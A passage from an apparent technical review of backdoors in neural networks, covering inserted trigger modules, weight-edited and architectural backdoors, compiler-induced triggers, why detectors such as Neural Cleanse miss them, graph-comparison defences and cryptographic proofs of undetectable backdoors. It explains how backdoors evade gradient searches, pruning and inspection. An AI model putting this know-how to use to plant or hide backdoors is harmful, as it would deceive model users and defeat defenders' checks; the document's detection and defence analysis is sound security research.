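The module's output contributes the first two terms, g′h + h′g. On a clean image, g′h is zero if h is zero. But h′g and the last term, −h′f, disappear only if h is also flat there, so that a small change to the image leaves h at zero. If h and h′ are both zero, only f′ remains, which is the gradient of the host without the module. A detector that computes gradients on clean images then gets the same numbers as it would for a clean model.

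Tang and colleagues trained h to be zero on clean images, so that g′h would also be zero. They do not prove the same for h′g. They say the training greatly reduced the gradient from the module's neurons in their experiments, but they report no measurements of that gradient.

A simple recogniser shows how small h′ can be. Let u be the share of the trigger that is present in the image, from 0 to 1, and let

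h = σ(k(u − 1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The constant k determines how sharply the recogniser switches on, and the slope of h is kh(1 − h). On a clean image, where u is 0, a k of 4 gives an h of 0.018 and a slope of about 0.07, which a detector might pick up. A k of 20 gives an h of 2 × 10⁻⁹ and a slope of 4 × 10⁻⁸, which would almost certainly be undetectable against the host's own gradient. The slope never exceeds kh, so unless k is enormous, a recogniser of this kind with an output near 0 also has a slope near 0. An output of 0.0001, the limit that Tang and colleagues used in their test of silence, corresponds to a k of about 9.2 and a slope of about 0.0009. Their test is therefore consistent with the argument, but it doesn't establish a slope as small as 4 × 10⁻⁸.

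A sharper recogniser is flatter on clean images but steeper near the trigger. At u = 1, the slope is k/4, which is 1 when k is 4 and 5 when k is 20. With k = 20, about 72% of the trigger must be present before the slope reaches 0.07.

This makes the argument stronger against NeuronInspect than against Neural Cleanse. NeuronInspect uses only clean images, where h is flat. Neural Cleanse changes the images as it searches, and if it came near the trigger by chance, the gradient would lead it to the trigger. It is unlikely to get that close by chance, because a 4 by 4 patch of dark and light pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, and until the search is close, it has only the host's gradient to follow.

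A module that recognises its trigger precisely can fail when the trigger is faint. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, tested eight backdoor attacks, including this module. When the trigger was 80% transparent, the module's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.3%, about chance for ten classes. The method of Gu and colleagues still worked 72.4% of the time. *TrojanZoo* attributes the difference to the module's need to recognise the trigger precisely.

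### What other detectors would have to work with

Tang and colleagues did not test any detector that reads weights or activations, but the module's design largely determines what such a detector would find. The module receives the image directly and connects to the host only at the output, so the host's weights don't change and its neurons respond to a clean image exactly as before. DFBScanner, which examines the last layer's weights, would therefore give the same result for the infected host as for the clean one.

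A tool that computes statistics over everything in the model file would include the module's weights. They are too few to shift an average, but they could affect a maximum or show up as extra layers in a layer-by-layer list. Whether they look unusual depends on how the attacker chose them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a study of verifying deployed networks, added backdoor neurons to image classifiers and acknowledged that their very large weights made them "quite obvious to detect". It also mentions a way to spread those weights over several layers.

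Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples in a model's training data. This attack puts none in the host's training data, because the attacker trains the module separately and keeps the triggered examples.

A defender may be able to remove some inserted modules without detecting them. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, so it suits a module that is inactive on those inputs better than it suits most poisoned networks. Pang and colleagues found that fine-pruning lowered the success rate of Tang and colleagues' module by 100 percentage points and clean accuracy by only 0.2. Retraining the model on adversarial examples also removed the backdoor completely, but lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Pang and colleagues think the module is fragile because its trigger is fixed and slight changes to the model can break it. Childress and colleagues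 write that pruning rarely works against structural backdoors, although it can disable simple ones with a single path. Tang and colleagues' module seems to be one of the simple ones.

The module may also leave a trace in the model's ordinary answers. In the general equation, y is exactly f when h is zero, but the merging layer that Tang and colleagues describe changes the host's probabilities even then. It scales them down and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The labels stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, but the probabilities become much more even. With the values in their paper, if the host gives a traffic sign's label a probability of 100%, the merged model gives it only about 32%. For an ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 possible labels, the figure is about 2%. A customer who looked at the probabilities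 as well as the accuracy would probably notice that something was wrong. Defenders can't count on this flaw, though, because a module that followed the general equation exactly would not have it.

### One odd label, or none

The detection experiment has a confound. The module infected all 43 traffic-sign labels, while each poisoned model had only one infected label. Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect both flag a label that differs from the others. Suppose Neural Cleanse correctly found a trigger of size 12 for every label in a model. The median would also be 12, so no label would stand out and the method would classify the model as clean, even without a vanishing gradient.

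Neural Cleanse has missed ordinary trained backdoors too. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse caught backdoors that sent all inputs to one label, but flagged no classes when the attack infected every class. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a backdoor that doesn't send inputs to any particular label, and Neural Cleanse found no outliers there either. Both backdoors were in the trained weights, so a silent module can't explain why Neural Cleanse missed them.

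Tang and colleagues did not rerun the detectors with only one label infected by the module, which would separate the two causes. Their pictures of the recovered triggers suggest that Neural Cleanse's search missed the module altogether, as expected from the gradient argument. The pattern recovered for an infected label was as large as the one for a clean label, but it would have been no larger than a 4 by 4 patch if the search had found the module's trigger. However, Tang and colleagues don't report the sizes, and it isn't clear where the clean label came from, because the module had infected every label in the model.

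Pang and colleagues ran tests that give better evidence. They describe the module as replacing the prediction with one target label, and they report that label's anomaly index, averaged over ten models. They also report the size of the recovered trigger and its overlap with the real one, from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (the same pixels). The real trigger had a size of 9. TABOR is a version of Neural Cleanse with extra limits on the search, and DeepInspect uses a generative network to propose triggers.

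| Detector | Index: poisoning (Gu) | Index: inserted module (Tang) | Trigger size: poisoning | Trigger size: module | Overlap: poisoning | Overlap: module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.08 | 0.04 | 4.98 | 35.16 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| TABOR | 3.26 | 0.89 | 5.63 | 43.37 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| DeepInspect | 0.54 | 0.01 | 9.65 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| NeuronInspect | 1.28 | 0.71 | – | – | – | – |
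| Artificial brain stimulation | 3.02 | not applicable | 17.74 | – | 0.42 | – |

The trigger sizes matter more here than the indices. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that works, and a trigger of size 9 existed, but it returned one about four times as large in a different place. TABOR did even worse. Infecting every label could hide a small trigger among other small triggers, but it couldn't make the search return a large one. So the search does fail to find the module, and the infection of every label can't explain all of the original result.

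NeuronInspect and DeepInspect both stayed below the threshold of 2 for all eight attacks, so we can learn little about the module from their results. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which NeuronInspect detected both poisoned traffic-sign models.

*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports a similar result for a later attack that also changes the architecture. The paper tested backdoors for different labels, and Neural Cleanse didn't find the real trigger for any of them. But the triggers in that attack are invisible, and Neural Cleanse often misses faint triggers in ordinary poisoned models too, so the failure may have had little to do with the architecture.

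### Backdoors that add nothing to the structure

Two attacks from 2021 also avoid poisoning the host, but they keep its architecture and change its existing weights. Comparing the module with these attacks helps to show which part of its advantage comes from being added to the host.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, overwrite a narrow path through the network, often a single channel in each layer, with a small, separately trained recogniser. Its output is near zero on clean inputs and large when the trigger appears, which raises the score of one label. This works much like the module of Tang and colleagues, except that it replaces part of the host network, which loses whatever that part did. On CIFAR-10, the median loss of accuracy was 0.24 points for VGG16 but 9.37 for MobileNet-V2, a compact design with less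 spare capacity. On ImageNet, the losses were 1.28 and 13.56 points respectively.

Childress and colleagues cite this attack as a demonstration of an architectural backdoor, but Qi and colleagues say their attack does not require changing the architecture. They contrast it with other researchers' attacks, which do require such a change because they add backdoor subnetworks as extra parts.

Their test of Neural Cleanse has only one infected label, "bird", so it avoids the confound. Neural Cleanse recovered triggers with a size below 5 from a network with an ordinary poisoned backdoor, and these matched the real trigger. The triggers it recovered from the network with the replaced path had a size above 40 and looked something like a bird. They worked about as well on the original clean network, so they were natural patterns for "bird", unrelated to the backdoor.

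Qi and colleagues give nearly the same explanation as Tang and colleagues. The score for "bird" is roughly the sum of the recogniser's output and the host's, so its gradient is roughly the sum of their gradients. The recogniser's gradient is much smaller, so the search follows the host's. If this is right, the recogniser's gradient disappears because the recogniser is separate from the normal task and inactive on clean inputs, whether the attacker added it or wrote it over existing weights.

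Fine-pruning reduced a poisoned backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, but Qi and colleagues' backdoor still worked 99.03% of the time afterwards. In their design, only the recogniser's last neuron has to be inactive on clean inputs. The earlier channels can be active, so pruning may not remove them.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) directly edit selected weights of a trained model. They look for neurons the model doesn't need for its normal task, then strengthen those neurons' response to the trigger and their effect on the attacker's label. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered inputs and reduced accuracy by about three points.

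Here the backdoor is more closely tied to the host, and the results against Neural Cleanse are mixed. Neural Cleanse flagged no more than 10% of the models that read handwritten digits when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, which is close to a fifth of the image. With a trigger of 8 by 8 pixels, Hong and colleagues had to let the backdoor's success rate fall to 93% to escape detection completely. So Neural Cleanse can still detect some of these backdoors, and an attacker who wants to avoid it has to use a larger trigger or accept a lower success rate.

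Other searches were less successful. Hong and colleagues used a different method to reconstruct triggers from simple fully connected networks. The patterns recovered from poisoned networks worked on 44% to 97% of images, while those from handcrafted networks worked on only 13% to 19%, close to the 10% expected by chance. They suggest that poisoning creates a broad region of inputs that set off the backdoor, which is easy for a search to find, while handcrafting creates a narrow one. On convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, though, the patterns worked poorly for both kinds of backdoor.

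Simple statistics on the weights did not reveal the backdoors either. Hong and colleagues kept their edits within the range of the weights already in each layer, so the resulting distributions looked normal, even next to those of a clean model. The detector that Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed for defenders with no data also failed to flag the handcrafted CIFAR-10 models.

| | Tang and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
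|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Module added | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Host's weights | Unchanged | One narrow path overwritten | Selected weights edited |
| Accuracy lost (points) | At most 0.1 | 0.24 to 13.56 | About 3 |
| Neural Cleanse | Missed it | Missed it | Depends on trigger size and success rate |

An attacker can therefore evade trigger inversion without adding anything to the network. Adding a module leaves the host's weights unchanged, so the host loses almost no accuracy and a statistical test of its weights has no change to detect. Hong and colleagues adjusted the weights to suit each detector, which an attacker who adds a module doesn't have to do. But the module is in the file, where a defender can find it.

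### Looking at every neuron

Tang and colleagues sketch a detector that would make use of this. For each neuron in the layers under inspection, the defender starts from a blank image and searches for a small pattern that activates the neuron strongly, by minimising

γ|x| − |a(x)|²

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on the image x, |x| is the size of the pattern, and γ sets how much size counts. Most neurons in a classifier should need a large pattern to activate, while a neuron that detects a trigger should need only a small one.

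This could work where Neural Cleanse fails, because it starts from a neuron inside the module instead of the model's final output. In the simple recogniser described earlier, this would be like measuring u instead of h. The slope of h is almost zero on a clean image, but u rises steadily as more of the trigger appears, so a search can follow that rise. However, a neuron that is completely switched off on a blank image gives the search no gradient at the start.

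The evidence so far is one picture, which shows that the method produced a pattern for one neuron in the module, in the position where the trigger goes. Tang and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they report no detection rate and no test of how often the method would flag a clean network. False alarms seem likely in the early layers of an image classifier, where many neurons normally respond to small features such as edges and spots.

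Artificial brain stimulation might also work on the module's neurons. The method raises one neuron's activation and checks whether the output moves to the same label on every image. Raising one of the module's output neurons should have this effect, since those neurons are designed to override the host. Pang and colleagues, however, list the method as not applicable because the attack leaves the original network intact and adds a separate part.

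Both methods work only if the defender's search includes the module's neurons. A tool that goes through only the standard layers of a known design, such as VGG16, will never reach them. If the tool instead lists every unit in the file, it will find a second network connected to one small patch of the image, and the defender may not need to test that network's neurons. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changes the architecture is easier to catch, because the defender can check the model against its specification. The same check would find nothing wrong with the models of Qi and colleagues or Hong and colleagues.

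## The case for reading the model's structure instead

Some researchers think structural insertions are easier to catch than backdoors in the weights, because a defender can inspect the added parts in the model file.

TrojAI's organisers took this view. Reese and colleagues argue that many models use well-known architectures with published designs, and that a supplier who departs from one should have to justify the change. They call it "relatively straightforward" for a buyer to check the network definition on delivery. They considered backdoors in the weights harder to find, so the programme studied only those, which limits what we can learn about inserted modules from its benchmark results. Childress and colleagues write that round 15 of the programme switched to structural backdoors, but the final report describes round 15 as a language-processing round and places all the backdoors in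 the weights.

The argument is plausible, but TrojAI did not test it. The argument assumes that the buyer receives the network definition, recognises the design, and later runs the same graph they checked. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that public code contains several versions of even standard networks such as LeNet5 and ResNet, with small differences that can affect performance. They believe these differences are harmless so far, but a buyer who finds one still has to work out what it does.

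### A backdoor that survives retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a backdoor that shows why a defender might need to read a model's structure. They added a connection that carries the original image past a network's convolutional layers to a pooling layer in the middle. A recogniser on this connection detects a small black-and-white checkerboard using fixed arithmetic, with no learned weights. It outputs almost zero for ordinary images and a very large number when the checkerboard is present, which swamps the features at the pooling layer.

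The researchers first tested the backdoor on CIFAR-10, assuming the user runs the model exactly as delivered. For each attack, they trained 50 models and reported the most effective one, since an attacker could also train many and choose the best.

| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data (method of Gu and colleagues) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
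| Edited weights (method of Hong and colleagues) | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Changed architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Here the architectural backdoor works no better than ordinary poisoning, but it has an advantage when the user changes the weights. In the second test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The backdoor planted by poisoning faded gradually and the one planted by editing the weights disappeared after one pass through the data, but the architectural one kept working.

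In the third test, the user kept the architecture but reset every weight and trained the network on a different task, recognising the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed both of the other backdoors completely. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy to random guessing, about an eighth of its normal value. It also modestly reduced accuracy on clean photographs. In Bober-Irizar and colleagues' example, the network labelled every photograph containing the checkerboard as Will Smith.

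Retraining from scratch is the most thorough repair for a backdoor in the weights, but it does not remove an inserted module, so a defender has to find the module and delete it.

### What the design reveals to an inspector

Bober-Irizar and colleagues identify three requirements a backdoor must meet to survive retraining, and each gives an inspector something to look for.

The recogniser needs a direct path from the input because retraining changes what the network's internal features represent. Filters swap places even when the user retrains on the same data, so a recogniser that reads those features will stop working. The backdoor also needs a route to the output that training can't block. If ordinary images often set off the recogniser, the network learns to cancel its effect. The first recogniser responded to white patches, which occur in many photographs, so its replacement responds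 to checkerboards, which are rarer.

An inspector can trace every connection that leaves the input. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that links the input to the output. Taken literally, this rule would miss their own design, because its added connection ends at a pooling layer that is followed by learned layers. A broader rule that flags any connection carrying the raw input past learned layers would catch their design, but it might also flag legitimate connections. Childress and colleagues note that connections that skip layers are common in benign networks such as ResNet. Those connections usually start from a hidden layer, though, rather than from the image.

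The recogniser should also work without learned weights, because retraining would overwrite them. Image classifiers normally process the image with learned filters, so a recogniser without them is unusual. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest using interval bound propagation to find parts of the network that have no learned weights. The defender starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then calculates the lowest and highest value each later operation can produce. Retraining changes these bounds for a learned layer but not for a fixed recogniser that reads the image directly. The defender would have to exclude ordinary operations that also have fixed bounds, such as a softmax, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1.

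The third requirement applies only to an attacker who wants a particular label. In most classifiers, the architecture treats all labels alike, and only the learned weights distinguish them. An attacker who doesn't know the future weights can cause errors but can't choose which label the network will give. Bober-Irizar and colleagues solved this by connecting the recogniser to a single output. After the network was retrained from scratch, it gave every triggered image the label they had chosen. But this design gave one output a connection that the others lacked. They thought this would be much easier to see, so they concentrated on the version that causes errors of any kind.

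They did not test any of these checks as a detector. Their preprint concludes that simple heuristics can protect users in practice, while the published version offers only "first principles for defences". The requirements apply only to attackers who expect the user to retrain the model. If the user will run the model as delivered, the recogniser can have learned weights, as it does in Tang and colleagues' module. An inspector who looks only for weight-free parts would miss that module. Comparing the model with a clean copy of its architecture should reveal inserted modules with or without learned weights.

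### Comparing two graphs

Static graph comparison checks a delivered model against a reference without searching for a trigger. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an accurate specification of each architecture for this purpose. The comparison has four steps:

1. Obtain a reference from a source the attacker could not have changed, such as the published design or code that the defender has reviewed.
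2. Put both graphs in one standard form. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models, lists every operation and connection. Software also makes harmless changes to a graph, and *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) gives several examples, including merging neighbouring operations, calculating constants in advance and removing redundant steps. The defender has to apply the same changes to both graphs or undo them.
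3. Match the operations, starting from the input. Two operations match if they do the same thing, with the same settings and sizes, to inputs that already match.
4. Examine whatever is left over.

Suppose a published image classifier has six operations, and the delivered file has seven:

| Published design | Delivered file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, then scaling | One convolution | Match after merging |
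| ReLU (sets negative values to zero) | ReLU | Match |
| Pooling | Pooling | Match |
| – | Pattern check on the image | Left over |
| – | Addition | Left over |
| Linear layer | Linear layer | Same operation, different input |
| Softmax | Softmax | Same operation, different input |

The missing scaling step can be innocent, because a compiler may have merged it with another operation. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the original model calculates (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 and the compiler replaces this with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are algebraically equal, so the defender can treat the two operations in the published design as one.

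The first real difference is at the linear layer. In the published design it receives the pooled features, but in the delivered file it receives those features added to another value. Tracing that value back leads to a pattern check that reads the original image. The file has only one more operation than the published design because the merging hid one of the two that were added, so counting operations would understate the change.

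The defender can now ask the supplier what the branch is for. They can also delete it and measure accuracy on clean images again. If accuracy stays the same, the branch contributes nothing to the normal task, and the defender can leave it out whether it is a backdoor or a harmless remnant of development.

Real graphs are harder to match. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a tool that compares versions of the same language model from two software libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. The versions can differ greatly even when they calculate the same function. For GPT-2, one library stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped and uses a different operation to multiply by it. One library also performs an attention calculation in a single operation, while the other splits it into several.

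EMERGE runs both versions on the same input and looks for intermediate values that agree. When two values agree but come from different operations, it looks for a general rule that would make the operations equal. It tries to prove the rule with a solver, a program that checks logical statements, or tests the rule on random inputs if the operations are too complex to prove it. Each accepted rule lets it match more of the graph. If the final outputs remain unmatched, it works backwards from them and reports the earliest difference that the accepted rules don't cover.

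The comparison took between 11 seconds and about six minutes per model, for models with up to 12 billion parameters. EMERGE detected 10 of 13 known bugs and identified the exact operation at fault for six of them. It also found eight previously unreported bugs. Comparing large graphs is therefore practical, at least for well-known models with two independent implementations.

Zhan and colleagues did not test EMERGE on backdoors, and its reliance on test inputs could be a weakness in detecting them. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that its inputs never activated, and a trigger recogniser is also inactive on nearly every input. If an added branch outputs zero in every random test, the tool could accept a rule that treats the graph as the same with or without the branch. A defender looking for backdoors should therefore accept only proven matches and inspect all other differences.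 Complex operations that the solver can't analyse would then need manual review, which would slow the comparison.

Childress and colleagues warn that static inspection often misses logic spread across many layers. This should matter much less when the defender has an exact reference, because the added operations have no counterpart in it, however far apart the attacker places them. Without a reference, the defender has to decide which parts look suspicious.

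### When there is no reference

A new architecture has no published design to compare it with. The defender can ask the designer for a specification and check the delivered model against it, which would catch later tampering but not a dishonest designer. Otherwise, the defender has to judge each part by its apparent purpose. In a study by Briglia and colleagues, only one of 14 reviewers could identify an inserted backdoor, even after a warning.

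For some backdoors, a defender can replace the reference with a rule that every clean model should satisfy. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) show in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that when a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, an attacker can add operations that copy one user's data into another user's answer. No clean model needs to do this, so they check whether each answer depends only on the request of the user who receives it.

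Their checker gives every user a number and tracks which users could have influenced each value in the graph, storing only the lowest and highest of their numbers. A value that depends only on user 2 has the label (2, 2). Adding it to a value from user 5 gives (2, 5), which means data from different users have mixed. Later operations can lower the first number or raise the second, but they can't make the two equal again, so an attacker can't hide the mixing further along the graph. If every output's label contains only the expected user's number, the checker has proved that the graph keeps users' data separate.

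Küchler and colleagues applied this to 1,680 model files from a public repository. They proved 361 safe in this sense and found that 269 mixed data between users. The mixing was unintentional and came from an operation that sets its numerical range using the whole batch. They got neither result for the other 1,050 files. A file could be checked only if its data sizes were fixed, its batch layout was recognisable and every operation in it had a tracking rule. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so an attacker could add a branch that becomes active at another size.

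The method doesn't extend easily to ordinary backdoors. A classifier's answer should depend on the user's image, and any part of the image may legitimately affect it. So a branch that reads a user's image and changes that user's answer breaks no rule about data flow.

### Architectures found by automated search

Automated architecture search makes an added branch harder to spot because the networks it produces are often irregular. The search program tries many combinations of standard operations and keeps those that score well. An attacker might also influence the search itself. Bober-Irizar and colleagues altered a search program to favour networks that respond to a trigger, but the effect was too weak to change many predictions and disappeared within a few passes of fine-tuning.

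Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, had more success with triggers that differ from image to image, which are produced by a separate network called the trigger generator. They searched 15,625 network designs for one that such a generator could easily learn to fool. The designs were built from five ordinary options, such as convolutions, pooling and connections that skip a step. They then trained the chosen design on clean data, trained a generator against it, and did the same for three other designs. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after a user retrains the network from scratch while the generator stays fixed.

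| Design | First training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the attacker's search | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ResNet18 | 59.7% | 31.2% |
| Random design 1 | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Random design 2 | 47.0% | 45.0% |

Graph comparison can't catch this attack because every operation in the chosen design is ordinary, the network has no separate branch to remove, and the delivered model matches the design that the search produced. The defender would have to check the search itself, including the available operations and the score being optimized. Neural Cleanse also missed the attack. It gave the attacker's label an anomaly index below 1 on all three datasets, probably because it looks for one trigger that works on every image.

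It is debatable whether the design found by the search is a backdoor. A generator trained against an unmodified ResNet18 succeeded on 59.7% of images, so the search seems to find designs that are more vulnerable than usual rather than designs with a hidden function. Pang, Li and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of convolutions act as shortcuts for recognising triggers. Changing the sizes of five convolutions in their design produced success rates from 48% to 87%. Childress and colleagues describe the result as a dormant branch, but the experiments don't establish this. A user can reduce the risk by choosing a familiar architecture, although the ResNet18 result shows that this doesn't remove it.

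### When the source code is clean

A defender can also miss a backdoor by checking only the source code. If an attacker adds a branch while exporting the model, the source code still matches the published architecture but the exported file doesn't. The defender must compare the exported file with a graph they have produced from the source code using a trusted copy of the export tool. They probably can't rely on the software that runs the file to do this. *ShadowLogic* (2025), which describes backdoors in ONNX files, found no built-in integrity check or graph signing in the documentation of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs such files.

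A compiler can add a branch even later, as it translates the graph through several intermediate forms into code for a particular chip. Some systems keep a readable final graph that another program interprets when the model runs, and the defender should compare this graph with the exported one. Other systems turn the whole model into machine code. Clifford and colleagues chose this option for their attack because it makes the original graph much harder to reconstruct.

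Clifford and colleagues examined one of their infected models, the language model BERT, with Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code. The overall structure looked the same as in a clean version, but one function of about 12,000 lines had gained about 600 more and called three extra functions. The names of those functions gave some indication of what they did, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model could remove the names, and 114 functions in this model already had only generic names. They concluded that finding such an inserted branch is possible for someone who knows the attack, but generally intractable for anyone else.

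The defender therefore needs to check the graph before compilation, then compile it with a compiler they trust instead of using the supplier's machine code. For safety-critical uses, Clifford and colleagues advise against both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that users can't verify. A digital signature isn't enough, because it shows only who signed the file. An honest supplier with an infected compiler would unknowingly sign the backdoored model.

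Users want proof that the machine code performs the same calculation as the original graph. Some newer tools provide part of this proof. *Axon* (2026), a program that makes models run faster, uses a solver to check that each change it makes preserves the result. Such checks protect against mistakes in the changes, but the user still has to know that nobody has altered the tool.

Even a compiler that no one has tampered with can create a backdoor that graph comparison won't find. When a compiler merges operations, rounding changes the results slightly, usually by a millionth or less. Chen, Peng and colleagues designed models that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong. After compilation with official, unmodified software, the trigger worked every time, while the models' predictions on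 clean inputs stayed the same. They showed this on six models with three compilers. The compiled graph contains only legitimate changes, so comparing it with the original reveals no extra operation to inspect. The defender therefore has to test both the original and the compiled model for backdoors.

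## The case that no efficient test can find every backdoor

Every inspection method described so far misses some backdoors. Better methods may catch more, but some cryptographers argue that no practical method will ever catch them all. They have proved that for certain kinds of model, telling a backdoored model from a clean one is as hard as solving problems that modern cryptography relies on.

Most of these proofs cover only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is a small restriction, because slower tests quickly become unusable as the problem grows.

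### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define undetectability by comparing two suppliers. An honest one runs a training procedure and delivers a model h, while a dishonest one runs a different procedure, delivers a model h̃ and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that h̃ gives a different answer. The change can differ from one input to the next, unlike a fixed trigger such as a yellow sticker. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans, and the supplier then sells applicants small changes that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

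A tester A receives one model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key, increases. The two probabilities are the tester's true positive rate and false positive rate. If they are almost equal at every threshold, the detector's ROC-AUC is almost exactly 0.5.

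Under this definition, a backdoor is undetectable if the model containing it looks like the output of the training procedure that honest suppliers use. The same backdoor may be obvious if honest suppliers use a different procedure.

Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on the tester's access. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it escapes every efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it also escapes efficient testers who have the complete model, including its weights and connections.

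### A backdoor that checks signatures

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. Their backdoor runs beside the classifier, treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. A tester without the secret key will almost certainly never submit a valid signature, so the model will almost certainly behave exactly like the original throughout testing.

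The theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The signature checker is h in the general equation y = gh + f(1 − h), so this backdoor is an inserted module. The theorem doesn't show that someone who reads the computational graph would miss it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to hide the checker from such a reader, and comparing the graph with a trusted reference should reveal it. They also show that some checkers can be shallow neural networks, which might make them less conspicuous, but they don't claim that this makes the checkers undetectable.

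Even a defender who finds the checker can't work out how to trigger it. Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even given the full description of the backdoored model. Trigger inversion therefore can't succeed against this backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the defender produce new ones either. By contrast, a defender who found Tang and colleagues' module could try all 65,536 patterns of dark and light pixels.

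Fine-tuning may not remove the checker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. The rewrite adds one layer and modestly increases the network's size.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result concerns a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, built from random Fourier features:

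h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The supplier draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier instead draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer.

To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the altered numbers from truly random ones. This problem, called continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on those lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which relies on the assumption that finding a faint pattern in high-dimensional data is hard.

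These backdoors add nothing to the network, so graph comparison would not reveal them. Even a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data wouldn't rule them out, because the supplier has changed only the random numbers. The customer would have to supply those numbers or demand proof that they were random.

The result has two weaknesses besides its narrow scope. First, the backdoor's key is the difference between a triggered input and the original, so anyone who sees one such pair can trigger the backdoor on any other input. Second, the backdoor in the Fourier version gives its owner no special power, even if it is undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's.

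Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testers who only query a model can't rule out a backdoor, and testers who read the weights can't rule one out in certain networks with random features. Their stated conclusion, that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader than the theorems support.

### Deeper networks and obfuscated ones

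Bogdanov and colleagues later proved white-box undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input into fewer values and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

Unlike the others, this backdoor gives the attacker a secret pattern that greatly changes an input but barely changes the network's output. Two very different images can therefore produce nearly the same output. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of lattice problems, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair.

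This backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. If the layer compresses n values into m, the rate at which any test flags backdoored models can exceed the rate at which it flags clean ones by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 values into 100, this limit is about 0.1. That is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can do better than chance.

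In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) allow any training method but assume that every supplier, honest or not, obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can add a white-box undetectable backdoor to such a network.

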